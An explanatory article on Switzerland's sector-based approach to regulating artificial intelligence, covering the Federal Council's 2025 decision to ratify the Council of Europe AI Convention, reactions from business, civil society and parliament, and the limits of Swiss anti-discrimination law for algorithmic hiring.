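# Reactions to Albert Rösti's AI regulation approach from Swiss civil society, business and parliament

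## What did the Swiss government decide in February 2025, and what has followed?

Switzerland has no law specifically on artificial intelligence. On 12 February 2025 the Federal Council, the seven ministers who jointly govern the country, decided against a general AI statute like the European Union's AI Act. It wants to ratify the AI Convention, a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law from the Council of Europe (a human-rights organisation separate from the EU), and to change existing Swiss laws where the treaty requires it. Work is also continuing on rules for single fields such as health care and transport, according to the government's press release of that day, *AI regulation* (2025). The government plans to rely partly on guidelines, industry standards and voluntary commitments.

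Albert Rösti, who heads the Federal Department of the Environment, Transport, Energy and Communications (DETEC), became the public face of this policy. His officials prepared the options, and he signed the Convention in Strasbourg on 27 March 2025. But he did not decide alone, and another department is writing the bill. The government promised a draft for the end of 2026 and now plans one for spring 2027. All the praise and criticism up to December 2026 concerns an outline, because nobody outside the administration can read the bill yet.

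### From the mandate to the options

For years the government had seen little need for new law. In 2019 a working group of several departments concluded that existing law was broadly sufficient, though it found gaps in particular fields. Then generative AI reached the public, and the EU and the Council of Europe wrote their rules. On 22 November 2023 the Federal Council asked DETEC and the Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (FDFA) for an overview of possible approaches by the end of 2024. It left the outcome open but required the approaches to build on existing Swiss law and be compatible with both the AI Act and the AI Convention. It also asked for special attention to fundamental rights.

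Within DETEC, the Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM in English, BAKOM in German) handled the task. About 25 federal offices worked on the resulting report, BAKOM's *Auslegeordnung zur Regulierung von künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025). Companies, researchers and civil society groups could present their positions at open meetings, and Rösti invited experts from all three groups to a discussion in September 2024. The Federal Office of Justice (Bundesamt für Justiz) contributed a 184-page legal study, *Rechtliche Basisanalyse im Rahmen der Auslegeordnung zu den Regulierungsansätzen* (2024). It found that Swiss law already applies in full to AI, that ratifying the Convention would require additions, and that moving towards the AI Act would require extensive legislation. A comparison of 20 countries found no dominant model, although all 20 recognised a need to act.

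OFCOM knew much less about the economy. It had no reliable figures on the size of the Swiss AI market, very few companies answered its questionnaire on the AI Act's effects, and it believed the options' costs could not yet be seriously estimated. The ministers therefore relied almost entirely on legal analysis and political judgement.

OFCOM's overview sets out three approaches, each of which builds on the one before. Under the most modest, each federal office would continue to adapt the laws in its own field when it saw a need, without ratification or central coordination. This would probably cost least and leave business the most freedom, but OFCOM judged that it would meet the government's aims only with difficulty. Some problems, such as the transparency of automated decisions, arise in every field, and offices that tackle them separately would probably reach different answers and leave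 gaps.

The middle approach was to ratify the AI Convention. Work in the individual fields would go on, but the federal government would coordinate it and add some rules that apply across all fields. OFCOM sketched a minimal and a further-reaching way of doing this, with examples of what each could contain:

| | Minimal implementation | Further-reaching implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Public register of AI systems | Systems that the state uses | Possibly private companies' systems too |
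| Risk and impact assessment | Public bodies and a limited circle of private ones | A wider private circle, more detail, perhaps an authority's confirmation |
| Non-discrimination | Possible further measures, without wider constitutional guarantees | Possibly stronger protection against discrimination by private parties |
| Supervision | Existing authorities, with power to investigate but not to decide or punish | Possibly powers to decide and to punish |
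| Coordination | An existing office or a network of offices | Possibly a new office |

The most ambitious approach was to ratify the Convention and implement it through a comprehensive product law close to the AI Act. Swiss AI systems would then meet the same standards as European ones, which could ease exports. But Switzerland would regulate AI almost as heavily as an EU member state does, even for companies that sell only at home, and would probably create new barriers to imports from non-EU countries that do not follow the AI Act.

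The Federal Council took the middle approach. OFCOM's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists its three instruments: ratification; legal changes that are as sector-specific as possible, with general rules only in areas central to fundamental rights, such as data protection; and measures without legal force. The usual name, the sector-based approach, is a little misleading because it suggests carrying on as before, which OFCOM's own report found inadequate.

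It is less clear whether the implementation will be minimal or further-reaching, which a member of parliament asked the government in an interpellation, a formal parliamentary question. The Federal Council's reply of 14 May 2025, reproduced in datenrecht.ch's *Interpellation Marti (25.3199)*, uses neither label. The Council wrote that the rules will mainly affect state bodies, and that private bodies will answer for their conduct where necessary if fundamental rights are potentially at stake. That is close to the minimal variant, but it leaves the drafters considerable freedom.

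### The reasons

The government says it aims to strengthen Switzerland as a place for innovation, safeguard fundamental rights (expressly including economic freedom), and increase public trust in AI. Given these aims, the choice makes sense as a compromise. Carrying on as before would serve business but do little for rights or trust, while copying the AI Act would burden companies that never sell to the EU. *Swiss AI Regulation*, by the commercial law firm Homburger, adds compatibility with the main trading partners as a further concern. The Federal Council wants to avoid what the Swiss call a "Swiss finish", meaning burdens on Swiss companies beyond those their EU competitors carry.

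The government also had a more technical and fairly strong argument against the AI Act model. Equivalent Swiss rules would not by themselves open the European market, because Switzerland and the EU would also have to amend their agreement on the mutual recognition of conformity assessments, under which each side accepts the other's product tests. OFCOM thought this could happen in 2028 at the earliest, since it depends on the wider package of treaties between Bern and Brussels. Switzerland would therefore have taken on the duties years before it could gain the market access. This argument about exports has no bearing on how well people in Switzerland are protected. On protection, the Federal Council answered in May 2025 that its approach still permits product rules for single sectors and bans on certain practices, but that it was too early to name any.

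Rösti's statements stay close to the three aims. Just before the decision, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, he stressed the opportunities AI offers society and the economy, according to the Swiss government's *Federal Councillor Albert Rösti at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit in Paris* (2025). A year later he chaired a meeting of the Digital Switzerland Advisory Board, where ministers meet people from business, research, politics and civil society. The government's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026) reports that he called transparency and traceability the key to public confidence, asked for room to develop and innovate, and said the protection of fundamental rights must not suffer.

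The press release on that meeting also gives a practical reason to begin with voluntary measures: they can start soon, whereas legislation usually takes several years. This supports voluntary measures as a stopgap but does not show that they can replace law. OFCOM had already concluded in its overview that self-regulation alone would not satisfy the Convention.

### What the AI Convention requires

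The Council of Europe adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024, after 57 countries negotiated it under a Swiss chair. It obliges states to protect human rights, democratic processes and the rule of law throughout an AI system's life cycle. They must apply the principles of human dignity and individual autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality and non-discrimination, data protection, reliability, and safe innovation. States must also provide legal remedies and procedural guarantees for people whose rights an AI system affects. They need a framework for assessing AI risks and impacts, and an effective body to supervise compliance.

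States can largely decide how to do all this. Under the treaty text published by the Council of Europe, they must match their measures to the severity and likelihood of the harm. The Convention doesn't ban any particular use of AI and only requires states to assess whether they need bans or moratoria. It excludes national defence, lets each state choose whether to apply it to national security, and exempts most research and development.

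The treaty's principles and duties apply directly to public authorities and to private parties acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, a state must "address" the risks and impacts in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, and must declare how it intends to do so. The Federal Council said in its May 2025 answer that this wording was meant to accommodate different legal systems, especially outside Europe, so that more countries could ratify.

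Swiss legal doctrine further limits how the Convention applies to the private sector. Fundamental rights mainly protect individuals against the state. They apply between private parties only where they have horizontal effect, either directly or through a provision of private law. The standard example is the constitutional guarantee of equal pay for women and men, which binds private employers. According to OFCOM's overview, the Convention covers the private sector only in such cases. The treaty would probably have little effect on a company whose AI system affects no such right.

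Swiss law already covers some of these duties well enough, such as protecting the integrity of democratic processes. Its rules on transparency, remedies and procedural guarantees do not go far enough. For example, the Data Protection Act requires those responsible to inform people about fully automated decisions, and OFCOM suggested extending this to partly automated ones. The largest gaps are in assessing risks and impacts and in supervising AI, where Swiss law has only scattered provisions.

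The EU AI Act, by contrast, is mainly a product safety law that sorts AI systems by risk. Minimal-risk systems face no obligations, limited-risk systems must meet transparency duties, and high-risk systems must satisfy strict requirements on data quality, documentation and risk assessment before they reach the market. A few uses, such as social scoring, are illegal. Public and private actors have the same duties. *The CoE Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a scholarly comparison, contrasts the AI Act's clear sanctions with the treaty's reliance on cooperation and political accountability.

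They are still compatible. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, holds that the Union should implement the Convention through the AI Act and, where relevant, other EU law. Parties can thus implement the same treaty through heavy or light domestic laws, so ratification alone gives little indication of how much protection people in Switzerland will get.

Despite the Swiss decision, the AI Act applies to Swiss companies that place an AI system on the EU market or whose system produces results for use in the EU. The Act affects 12 of the 20 product sectors in the mutual recognition agreement, including machinery, lifts, toys and medical devices. Once the EU's high-risk rules apply to these products, a Swiss manufacturer whose machine contains high-risk AI will need an additional assessment by a body in the EU and an authorised representative there.

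### Who does what, and by when

Three departments share the work on the bill, although press reports speak of Rösti's policy. The Federal Department of Justice and Police (FDJP), under Beat Jans, leads the drafting through its Federal Office of Justice, with help from DETEC and the FDFA. DETEC, through OFCOM, coordinates the non-binding measures, on which the economics department also works. The Federal Council as a whole decides what goes to consultation and to parliament. Critics who want stricter rules for companies must therefore convince the FDJP's drafters and a majority of the Federal Council's seven members, not only Rösti.

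Switzerland was the fifteenth signatory to the Convention, according to the Council of Europe (2025). The Convention will bind Switzerland only after ratification. On 27 October 2025 the Federal Office of Justice held a participatory working day on the implementation. Its report, *Synthèse de la journée de travail participative du 27 octobre 2025*, still gave the end of 2026 as the deadline for the preliminary draft. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Regulation of AI* gave the same deadline for the draft and for a plan to implement the voluntary measures.

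The draft will miss that date. On 28 October 2026 the Federal Council took note of the state of the work, as Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026) reported. The same day, OFCOM announced the consultation for spring 2027 without giving a reason for the delay. When the Federal Council defended the original deadline in May 2025, it cited the size of the law and the regulatory impact assessment it requires. These could easily explain a delay of a few months, but this is a guess. OFCOM did publish two interim results in October: a survey of AI measures in all federal agencies and a guide that helps associations and companies write voluntary codes of conduct.

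OFCOM also named the draft's five subjects: transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. The Federal Chancellery's earlier list included only the first four, but it was open-ended, so adding the fifth may not be a change of course. The addition still matters because risk assessment is one of the two areas where Swiss law has the most to add. The content of the rules on each subject is still unknown. The law firm Homburger expected stricter transparency duties, mandatory labels for AI-generated content and limits on AI-driven surveillance such as facial recognition, but this was a forecast, not a government commitment.

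The rules are still years away, even on the new timetable. Cantons, parties and interest groups will first comment on the draft in the consultation. The Federal Council will then revise it and send it to parliament with an explanatory dispatch, and both chambers must approve it. Ratification is subject to an optional referendum, so 50,000 voters can force a popular vote by signing a request for one within 100 days.

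## Why did business associations welcome the decision?

Business associations welcomed the decision mainly because Switzerland would get no general AI law and the Federal Council would change existing laws only where it had to. economiesuisse, the umbrella association of Swiss business, responded the same day with *Gute Nachricht aus dem Bundesrat* (2025), "good news from the Federal Council". The Swiss Bankers Association's *Federal Council decides on regulatory approach to AI in Switzerland* (2025) followed two days later. Neither statement mentions the AI Convention, although ratifying it was the core of the decision. Because the associations were welcoming restraint, their reaction is a poor guide to how they will receive a bill that gives companies new duties.

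### economiesuisse's case for existing law

According to economiesuisse, existing laws already apply to AI, and many Swiss laws are "KI-ready", meaning fit for AI. Most of them are technology-neutral, so they regulate what people and companies do, whatever tool they use. The association therefore argued that lawmakers should make only selective changes.

economiesuisse had made this case in detail fourteen months earlier in *KI in der Schweiz* (2023), which goes through the law field by field and concludes that it offers an adequate remedy in practically every case. The Data Protection Act applies directly to AI. Someone who insults or deceives others with a deepfake may violate their personality rights or commit a crime. The paper cites several protections against discrimination, including the constitution, which mainly binds the state, and special laws on gender equality and disability.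 It also cites the civil-law protection of personality, under which a company may act unlawfully if it treats a customer worse because of a protected trait.

All this shows that the law applies to AI, not that it is sufficient. The legal study that BAKOM (OFCOM's German name) published with its overview found that Swiss law applies in full but needs changes. economiesuisse concedes in its own paper that personality law gives no absolute protection against unequal treatment. It also holds that people must know when an AI system has made a decision, and names the Data Protection Act as the basis. But that Act's duty to inform covers only fully automated decisions. If a bank employee signs a loan refusal that a model recommended, the customer may never learn that a model was involved. The association's principle therefore arguably requires a broader law than the one it defends.

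economiesuisse's second argument is that Switzerland should regulate the process and leave the tool alone. It does not want lawmakers to restrict the technology in order to prevent every problem in advance. They should wait for concrete gaps or abuses and then answer them within the sector concerned. economiesuisse had given a reason for this in 2023: nobody can define AI precisely enough for a statute, so a law about the technology will either miss its target or need constant revision. The EU's long struggle over a definition gives this some force. But the AI Act attaches its heaviest duties to risky uses, so it is less a law about the tool than the slogan implies. And Switzerland cannot avoid the problem of definition altogether, because the AI Convention contains a definition of its own.

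The preference for sectoral solutions has another weakness. BAKOM surveyed existing and planned rules across the sectors and found that AI raises similar problems in all of them, especially opaque decisions, data protection and discrimination, although the importance of each problem varies by sector. This is a reason to write some rules that apply across all sectors, as the Federal Council intends to do in a few areas. economiesuisse noted that intention without objecting to it.

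Business associations also made an economic argument, alongside their legal ones. Economiesuisse's president, Christoph Mäder, wrote in *Künstliche Intelligenz gescheit regeln* (2025) that AI could raise Switzerland's annual output by 80 to 85 billion francs if the country uses it intensively. The figure comes from a study that economiesuisse published with Google, which sells AI services. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show how much of that gain would be lost under a stricter law, which the argument needs to establish.

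### Can Swiss rules differ from the EU's and still fit them?

economiesuisse makes two demands about the EU. It rejects regulation on the model of the AI Act, because strict or detailed rules could slow innovation and put Swiss companies at a greater disadvantage against competitors in less regulated countries. Yet it also wants Swiss rules to be compatible with foreign ones, above all the EU's, so that no new trade barriers arise. Mäder put the two together: Switzerland should find a solution that suits its main export markets and use the remaining room for pragmatic approaches.

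Whether this works depends on what "compatible" means. In a modest sense, two sets of rules are compatible if a company can obey both. A lean Swiss law should usually pass this test, since a company that meets the stricter European standard will usually meet a lighter Swiss one too. But different labelling rules could still cause trouble. In August 2026 the EU began to require clear labels on AI-generated content and on services such as chatbots, with high fines for violations, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *EU führt Kennzeichnungspflicht für KI-Inhalte und -Dienste ein*. If the Swiss bill prescribed a different label, a provider with customers in both markets might have to maintain two versions of the same chatbot. Swiss lawmakers could avoid this by accepting the EU's label or by requiring none.

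Compatibility can also have a more demanding meaning, that the EU accepts Swiss product tests so exporters do not pay for a second one. This conflicts with economiesuisse's rejection of a Swiss version of the AI Act, because mutual recognition requires equivalent rules. The AI Act will require some Swiss manufacturers to have an extra assessment and an EU representative, and a lean Swiss law cannot remove these trade barriers. economiesuisse acknowledged that the AI Act affects Swiss companies active in the EU, but proposed no way to avoid these costs.

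A partial solution would be for Switzerland to adopt the AI Act's product requirements only in sectors that depend on mutual recognition, such as machinery or medical devices. The Federal Council has left open the option of product rules for individual sectors. Such rules would help exporters but burden manufacturers in the same sectors that sell only in Switzerland, and the EU would still have to update the recognition agreement. An umbrella association probably has both kinds of company as members, which may be why its formula stays general.

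### Where business voices differ

The Swiss Bankers Association agrees with economiesuisse on most points. It wrote that Switzerland does not need exhaustive and complex rules like the AI Act, that existing law is largely sufficient as a basis, and that lawmakers should assess the regulatory impact before they change anything. Banks use AI to detect fraud and money laundering or to search internal documents, and the association said the difficulty for them is mostly in putting existing rules into practice through technical and organisational measures.

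But the bankers' association also made a proposal that fits poorly with a sector-based approach. Financial companies already follow risk-based rules that cover their use of AI, and the association suggested examining whether these rules could apply to all sectors, in the interest of fair competition. A bank that must manage the risks of its models would like a technology company offering similar services to do the same. If lawmakers took up the suggestion, companies outside finance would face duties that go well beyond economiesuisse's "selective repairs".

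Before the decision, a position paper by Swico (2024), the digital industry association, had already described the Swiss path to success as pragmatic and oriented towards opportunities. In autumn 2025 the association opposed even a parliamentary motion asking the Federal Council for a coordinated strategy against the abuse of images, including blackmail with intimate pictures. Swico's *Sessionsrückblick Herbstsession 2025* (2025) acknowledges the concern but argues that the civil code, data protection law and criminal law already offer enough protection. For prevention it prefers "shared responsibility", and it points to a coalition of technology companies that is developing standards for telling genuine photographs from AI-generated ones.

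digitalswitzerland, which promotes digitalisation across industries, has put its effort into skills. Rösti spoke at its forum in Bern on 15 September 2026, a preparatory event for the AI summit that Geneva will host in June 2027. According to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026), he assigned innovation mainly to business and research and trust to the state, and said that one country could not answer many of the open questions about regulation alone. The association presented first plans for a campaign to promote AI skills. This fits Rösti's emphasis on opportunity, though a skills campaign commits digitalswitzerland to no view on what the bill should contain.

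The clearest business call for binding rules came from an American company and concerned liability. Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, demanded at the AI for Good summit in Geneva that companies be liable for the damage their AI systems cause, according to Netzwoche's *Salesforce-Chef fordert Haftungsregeln für KI-Anbieter* (2026). Benioff does not generally advocate heavy regulation. In *Digitalregulierung der EU innovationsfreundlicher ausgestalten (Digital Simplification Package)* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's lobby register, Salesforce asks the EU for simpler, technology-neutral and risk-based rules that would give businesses the legal certainty to invest. The company also plans to spend $1 billion on AI in Switzerland over five years, according to AWP Alliance News' *Salesforce plans USD1 billion AI-centric investment in Switzerland* (2026).

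Benioff touched on a gap in liability law that economiesuisse had itself described in a 2023 paper. economiesuisse gave the example of a robot mower that cuts the neighbour's flowers instead of its owner's lawn. The neighbour seeks compensation from the owner, who turns to the manufacturer. If a component was defective, the Product Liability Act may provide a basis for a claim. If every part worked but the robot made a bad choice, the answer is less clear. It is also uncertain whether an AI system counts as software under the Act. The EU was then revising its product liability rules to deal with software, products that change after sale and the difficulty of proving a defect. economiesuisse wrote that Swiss lawmakers should seriously consider the same questions. However, liability is not among the five subjects that OFCOM has named for the draft law.

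The example also complicates Mäder's argument that existing, technology-neutral law gives companies the certainty to plan. He is partly right, because general principles need fewer amendments than detailed rules. But a company also wants to know how a court will apply a principle to its product. economiesuisse expected judges to settle several open questions on copyright and liability over time. Until they do, a company knows which statute applies but may not know whether it would win a case.

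### The voluntary route

Business associations also welcomed the government's plan to use non-binding measures. economiesuisse mentioned industry agreements and commitments to self-declaration, under which companies disclose their own practices. Some such measures already exist at company level. Swico (2024) offers its members a template for internal guidelines on how employees should use AI. The telecoms company Swisscom has a list of questions about each system, covering how the manufacturer or Swisscom checked it for bias, what measures prevent distortions, and what data was used to train it. The list prompts staff to look for problems they might otherwise miss, but outsiders cannot tell from the questions alone which answers would stop a project.

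The media industry has gone further. In 2026 publishers, private broadcasters, the public broadcaster SRG SSR and the news agency Keystone-SDA presented a common code that refers to the AI Convention. Under the code, as described in Swissinfo's *Swiss media adopts AI code of conduct*, media companies remain responsible for everything they publish, whether or not they used AI. They must train their staff, respect copyright and data protection, take steps against false information, label AI content and explain publicly how they use AI. Anyone with a complaint goes first to the company. An independent ombudsman handles serious cases and those the parties cannot settle, and publishes an annual report. An advertising research institute has developed a certificate and quality label to go with the code.

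Tom Sperlich, in *Swiss media industry adopts AI code*, calls these rules binding and says they are due to be implemented by the end of the year. They bind participants who have promised to follow them, whereas a statute would also apply to those who made no such promise.

The government took up such examples on 10 February 2026, when Rösti chaired a meeting of the Digital Switzerland Advisory Board that considered ideas for self-regulation from the media and energy industries. According to the Swiss government, participants from politics, business, academia and civil society "broadly welcomed" the plan to develop a legal framework and promote non-binding measures at the same time. This is only limited evidence of goodwill, because the government hosted the meeting and its account names no outside participants and records no objections. It also doesn't show support for voluntary measures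 alone, since the plan combined them with law.

On 28 October 2026 OFCOM published its guide to an AI code of conduct, which it calls a toolkit for associations and companies. According to OFCOM, the guide provides ready-made text at three levels of detail and suggests a process for drawing up a commitment. A small association can presumably start with a short statement of principles, while an industry with more experience or greater risks can choose fuller wording. They are free to choose because this part of the policy will not be binding, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung*.

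This is also the main objection to it. No authority can make a company sign a code, and one that signs and then breaks its word risks embarrassment more than a penalty. How much embarrassment matters depends on the industry. News organisations depend on their audience's trust, and readers can see at least some of what they publish. Manuel Kugler (2026), in *Wie Schweizer Firmen KI verantwortungsbewusst einsetzen*, gives the different example of a recruitment algorithm that disadvantages women. A rejected applicant is not a customer of the company that made the software and may never learn that it played a part. Public pressure is weak where the people affected cannot see the harm. Kugler also observes that dozens of companies have already published ethical principles for AI but find responsible use complicated in practice because it mixes ethics, law and behaviour, so more principles will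 not necessarily help them.

Defenders argue, as the government does, that voluntary measures can start years before a law. Until parliament has finished, voluntary codes may be the only new protection in many fields. But the government's own part has not been especially quick. OFCOM's guide appeared more than twenty months after the decision, and it only helps others start writing codes. The media industry had already presented its code by then, and Swico's template is older than the decision. Speed is therefore an advantage mostly where an industry already wants to act. Elsewhere, someone must first persuade companies to take part, and the prospect of a binding law is probably the best way to do that.

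## Why do digital-rights groups and researchers call it too slow or too weak?

Civil-society critics do not necessarily want a Swiss copy of the EU's AI Act. AlgorithmWatch CH, a Zurich non-profit that studies how algorithms affect people, set out its demands three months before the government's decision. In *Welche KI wollen wir?* (2024), the group doubted that a single AI law would be the right way to protect fundamental rights and preferred targeted changes in different fields of law, plus some requirements that apply everywhere. It wanted lawmakers to regulate the effects of a system, if possible without a technical definition of AI, and it called ratification of the AI Convention an important first step. economiesuisse could agree with much of this, and the Federal Council's decision roughly follows it.

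The disagreement is about what the new rules will contain and when they will arrive. AlgorithmWatch CH asked for an "ambitious" implementation of the Convention. It also wanted the rules in statutes and warned against leaving too much to opaque, industry-dominated standard-setting, whereas the government intends to rely partly on industry standards. *Which AI do we want?*, the English version of Müller and Pannatier's paper, says that society should not have to depend on the discretion of technology companies. In September 2024, AlgorithmWatch CH had already appealed to the Federal Council to make protection against discrimination a priority, together with 45 organisations, more than 70 people from research and business, and members of parliament from six parties.

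### Too slow, and because of lobbying?

Nine days after the decision, the Alternative Liste, a left-wing party in Zurich, published a column saying the Federal Council was moving in the right direction, but too hesitantly and with too little foresight. The party expected rules only around 2028 and demanded faster action, including from cantons and municipalities. It also accused the government of letting business choose the regulation it would like while dealing with risks case by case. It said the Federal Council was avoiding three problems: fundamental rights, the quality of public debate, and sustainability. AlgorithmWatch CH's paper has the same three themes and some nearly identical sentences, so the column is better read as political support for that group's analysis than as independent analysis.

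The charge of avoidance is only partly fair. Fundamental rights are among the government's stated aims, and the Federal Council had separately asked DETEC to draft a law on large online platforms, with duties on transparency, hate speech and users' complaints. That project was also slow. AlgorithmWatch CH had expected the consultation at the end of 2024, but in mid-October 2025 the Federal Office of Justice still described the law as a draft for DETEC to write. The party is right about sustainability, which is not one of the AI bill's five subjects.

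The media and telecoms union syndicom made a similar estimate in its June 2025 congress resolution, *Mitwirkungsrechte der Arbeitnehmenden stärken! Künstliche Intelligenz in der Schweiz mit Rechenschaftspflicht regulieren* (2025). It expected the draft in almost two years and the new rules about two years after that. This was more pessimistic than the official deadline at the time, but it looks accurate now that the draft has been delayed to spring 2027. If the second half of the estimate also holds, the rules will apply from about 2029, four years after the decision.

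The government and business reasonably respond that existing law still applies to AI in the meantime. The federal data protection commissioner stated in May 2025 that the Data Protection Act applies directly to AI systems that process personal data. How much harm the delay does therefore depends on how well existing law works.

Angela Müller, who heads AlgorithmWatch CH, also offers a political explanation. In June 2026 the news site watson published Heimann's interview with her, *«KI ist keine unaufhaltsame Naturgewalt»*, under a headline that attributes Switzerland's slow pace to "intensive lobbying". The interview appeared before OFCOM announced the postponement to 2027, so the charge concerns the process as a whole. Müller argues that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and similar companies combine economic, public and political power as no earlier companies did. Public authorities, schools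 and the media can hardly avoid their products, and the companies also run the platforms on which people form their opinions.

This gives a reason to think that technology companies could influence a government, but it doesn't establish that they delayed this law. A record of meetings after which officials dropped a proposal or moved a deadline, for example, would be evidence of that. Business associations were enthusiastic about the decision, but that is equally consistent with companies having delayed the law and with the government having wanted light regulation anyway. OFCOM's preparatory meetings were also open to civil society, so companies were not the only ones with access.

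Besides faster legislation, Müller wants AI companies to meet conditions before their products reach the market, a requirement close to the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. She also wants support for journalism, and public money for AI research so that alternatives to the large companies' products can emerge.

### A rejected job application under current law

The most detailed case against relying on existing law concerns algorithmic discrimination, in which an automated system treats people worse, without justification, because of a protected trait. Two official advisory bodies, the Federal Commission for Women's Issues (EKF) and the Federal Commission against Racism (EKR), asked legal scholars at the universities of Basel and Zurich to examine the problem. In *Schutz vor algorithmischer Diskriminierung*, Braun Binder, Thouvenin and colleagues (2025) conclude that Swiss law does not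 adequately protect people against discrimination by private parties, whether or not algorithms are involved. The constitution's general ban on discrimination binds only the state, and private law has no general equivalent.

Suppose a private company uses software to score applications for a warehouse job. The software learned from the company's past decisions, when it mostly hired Swiss men. A recruiter glances at each file, sees the score and rejects almost everyone with a low one. The rejected applicants include a Swiss woman and a man from Serbia, both well qualified.

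The applicants may never find out that software was involved, because the Data Protection Act's duty to inform covers only fully automated decisions. If the software had rejected them on its own, they could also have asked for the logic behind the decision and a human review. These special rights do not apply here because a recruiter with the authority to decide otherwise took part, even if the recruiter trusted the score far too much. The applicants can still ask which of their own data the company processed, but they cannot see the other applicants' data, which they would need to notice a pattern.

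If they learn about the software anyway, the woman has the better legal position. The Gender Equality Act prohibits discrimination at work whether a human or a machine makes the decision, so the employer remains responsible. The Act also eases the burden of proof, so a claimant only has to make discrimination plausible and the employer must then rebut it. Braun Binder and colleagues think systematic differences in hiring results could be enough to shift the burden to the employer. A court would first have to accept that the eased burden covers hiring as well as treatment on the job.

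No comparable statute protects the man. He could rely on an employer's duty to protect its employees' personality, but legal scholars disagree about whether this duty already applies to applicants. He could also rely on the civil code's general protection of personality. A few scholars count discrimination as a violation of personality, and the paper takes the same view, but the Federal Supreme Court has never recognised this. The agreement on free movement also gives citizens of EU and EFTA states a right to equal treatment, but it does not cover a Serbian citizen.

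Swiss courts have ruled against discriminatory hiring before. In 2005 a labour court in Lausanne ruled against an employer who had cited an applicant's dark skin when rejecting them. In 2006 a labour court in Zurich ruled against a cleaning company that had decided to hire nobody from the Balkans. In both cases the court could examine a reason or a policy. Scoring software may leave neither, because even the company often can't tell which features of an application lowered the score.

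### Why proof is so hard

Deleting sex and nationality from the data may not solve the problem, because the software may use other features that stand in for them, known as proxies. For example, a career break might stand in for being a mother, and a foreign school for origin. The Serbian applicant's case could depend on whether the law treats the use of proxies as direct or indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means that someone is worse off because of a protected trait. Indirect discrimination means that a neutral rule disadvantages one group much more than others without good reason. The Federal Supreme Court has so far found indirect discrimination only in cases about sex, mainly concerning pay in typical women's professions. The protection of personality probably does not cover indirect discrimination at all.

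Braun Binder and colleagues argue that discrimination by proxy is direct, because the protected trait still causes the disadvantage, though many writers abroad treat it as indirect. If it were not direct, they argue, a company could escape the prohibition by replacing the trait with a proxy. The argument is good but hard to apply. If nobody can see which features the software uses, a court can judge only by its results, and a truly neutral criterion that happens to affect one group more can produce the same results. Braun Binder and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still have to work out what evidence of proxy discrimination a court should require.

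They expect courts to demand statistics, which a single applicant doesn't have. Someone could get round this by feeding the software invented applications that differ only in the applicant's sex or origin and comparing the scores. This should be easier than testing a human recruiter, who may remember the last application or behave differently under observation. The researchers therefore see AI as both a danger and a chance to discover discrimination. But testing requires access to the software, which a rejected applicant has no obvious way to get.

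Under the code of civil procedure, associations that defend a particular group may sue over violations of its members' personality rights. They can ask a court to stop the violation or declare it unlawful, but cannot claim damages. Such suits help against discrimination only if courts accept that discrimination violates personality rights.

economiesuisse relies on the same provision when it defends existing law. Braun Binder and colleagues partly support it: they see the greatest potential for better protection under current law in the protection of personality, and they know of no scholar who expressly rejects that reading. But they doubt that the Federal Supreme Court will adopt it, since judges would be taking a step that normally belongs to parliament. The business association is therefore right that a suitable provision exists, though an applicant who sues today would be paying to find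 out whether it works.

### What the scholars propose and the commissions demand

The paper's most far-reaching proposal is a general equal-treatment act that prohibits direct and indirect discrimination by the state and by private parties. Claimants would only have to show that discrimination is plausible, proceedings would normally be free, and specialised organisations could sue. Germany and Austria already have such laws. The act would apply to people and machines alike, so it would meet business's demand for technology-neutral law. Business might still object. The paper concedes that the act would interfere quite strongly with freedom of contract, but considers this justified.

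To limit the burden, they suggest that a company could be ordered to stop discriminating if it was negligent, but could have to pay compensation only if it discriminated intentionally. This would protect companies from large claims over honest mistakes. It would also leave most victims of biased software without compensation, because companies rarely set out to build a biased system.

The two commissions adopted their own demands in September 2025 and presented them alongside the opinion that November. EKF and EKR's *Schutz vor algorithmischer Diskriminierung* (2025) calls the equal-treatment act indispensable. It also recommends independent supervisory bodies with a permanent advisory board from research and civil society, a national advice centre, a public register of the federal administration's algorithmic systems, and routine spot checks of AI-supported decisions, at least in public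 administration.

The commissions are more confident than their experts on two points. They want a new principle in the Data Protection Act that nobody may suffer discrimination through the processing of their data. Braun Binder and colleagues discuss this option but warn that it fits badly into a law about privacy and would burden an already overworked data protection commissioner. The commissions also want the duty to inform people extended to cover largely automated decisions, with different duties for public bodies and companies. The experts support this for public bodies. For companies, they would first check whether anyone reads such notices and whether the benefit justifies the cost. They prefer a right to obtain, on request, the data and logic behind a largely automated decision.

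In the warehouse example, a right of access would be cheaper for the company and more useful to an applicant who already suspects something. But the woman and the man would have no reason to suspect anything without a short notice that software scored their applications, so the two measures work better together.

The commissions also demand that public authorities use an AI system only if officials, the people affected and appeal bodies can follow its reasoning. They argue that authorities must give reasons for their decisions, and that an official who doesn't understand a recommendation cannot check whether it rests on a prohibited ground. The legal opinion notes that officials will hardly understand a machine-learning system's decisive factors even when these can be disclosed, so a strict reading of this requirement could exclude many modern systems from official decisions.

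Elisabeth Baume-Schneider, the minister of home affairs, opened the conference at which the commissions presented all this. According to EKF and EKR's *Diskriminierende Algorithmen* (2025), she stressed that the risks must be taken seriously and that Switzerland should promote conditions for AI free of discrimination. She supported the commissions' aim but did not promise the law they wanted.

The Federal Office of Justice (Bundesamt für Justiz) answered more precisely in *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats* (2025), the fact sheets for its working day of 27 October 2025. The Convention creates no new fundamental rights, so it does not oblige Switzerland to pass an equal-treatment act, but protection against discrimination must be as effective where AI is involved as where it is not. The office accepted that stronger anti-discrimination law, if politicians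 wanted it, would also help with AI, and named more transparency and compulsory risk analyses as targeted alternatives. It also noted that the Federal Council had proposed extending the disability equality act, whose employment provisions now cover only federal staff, to all employment.

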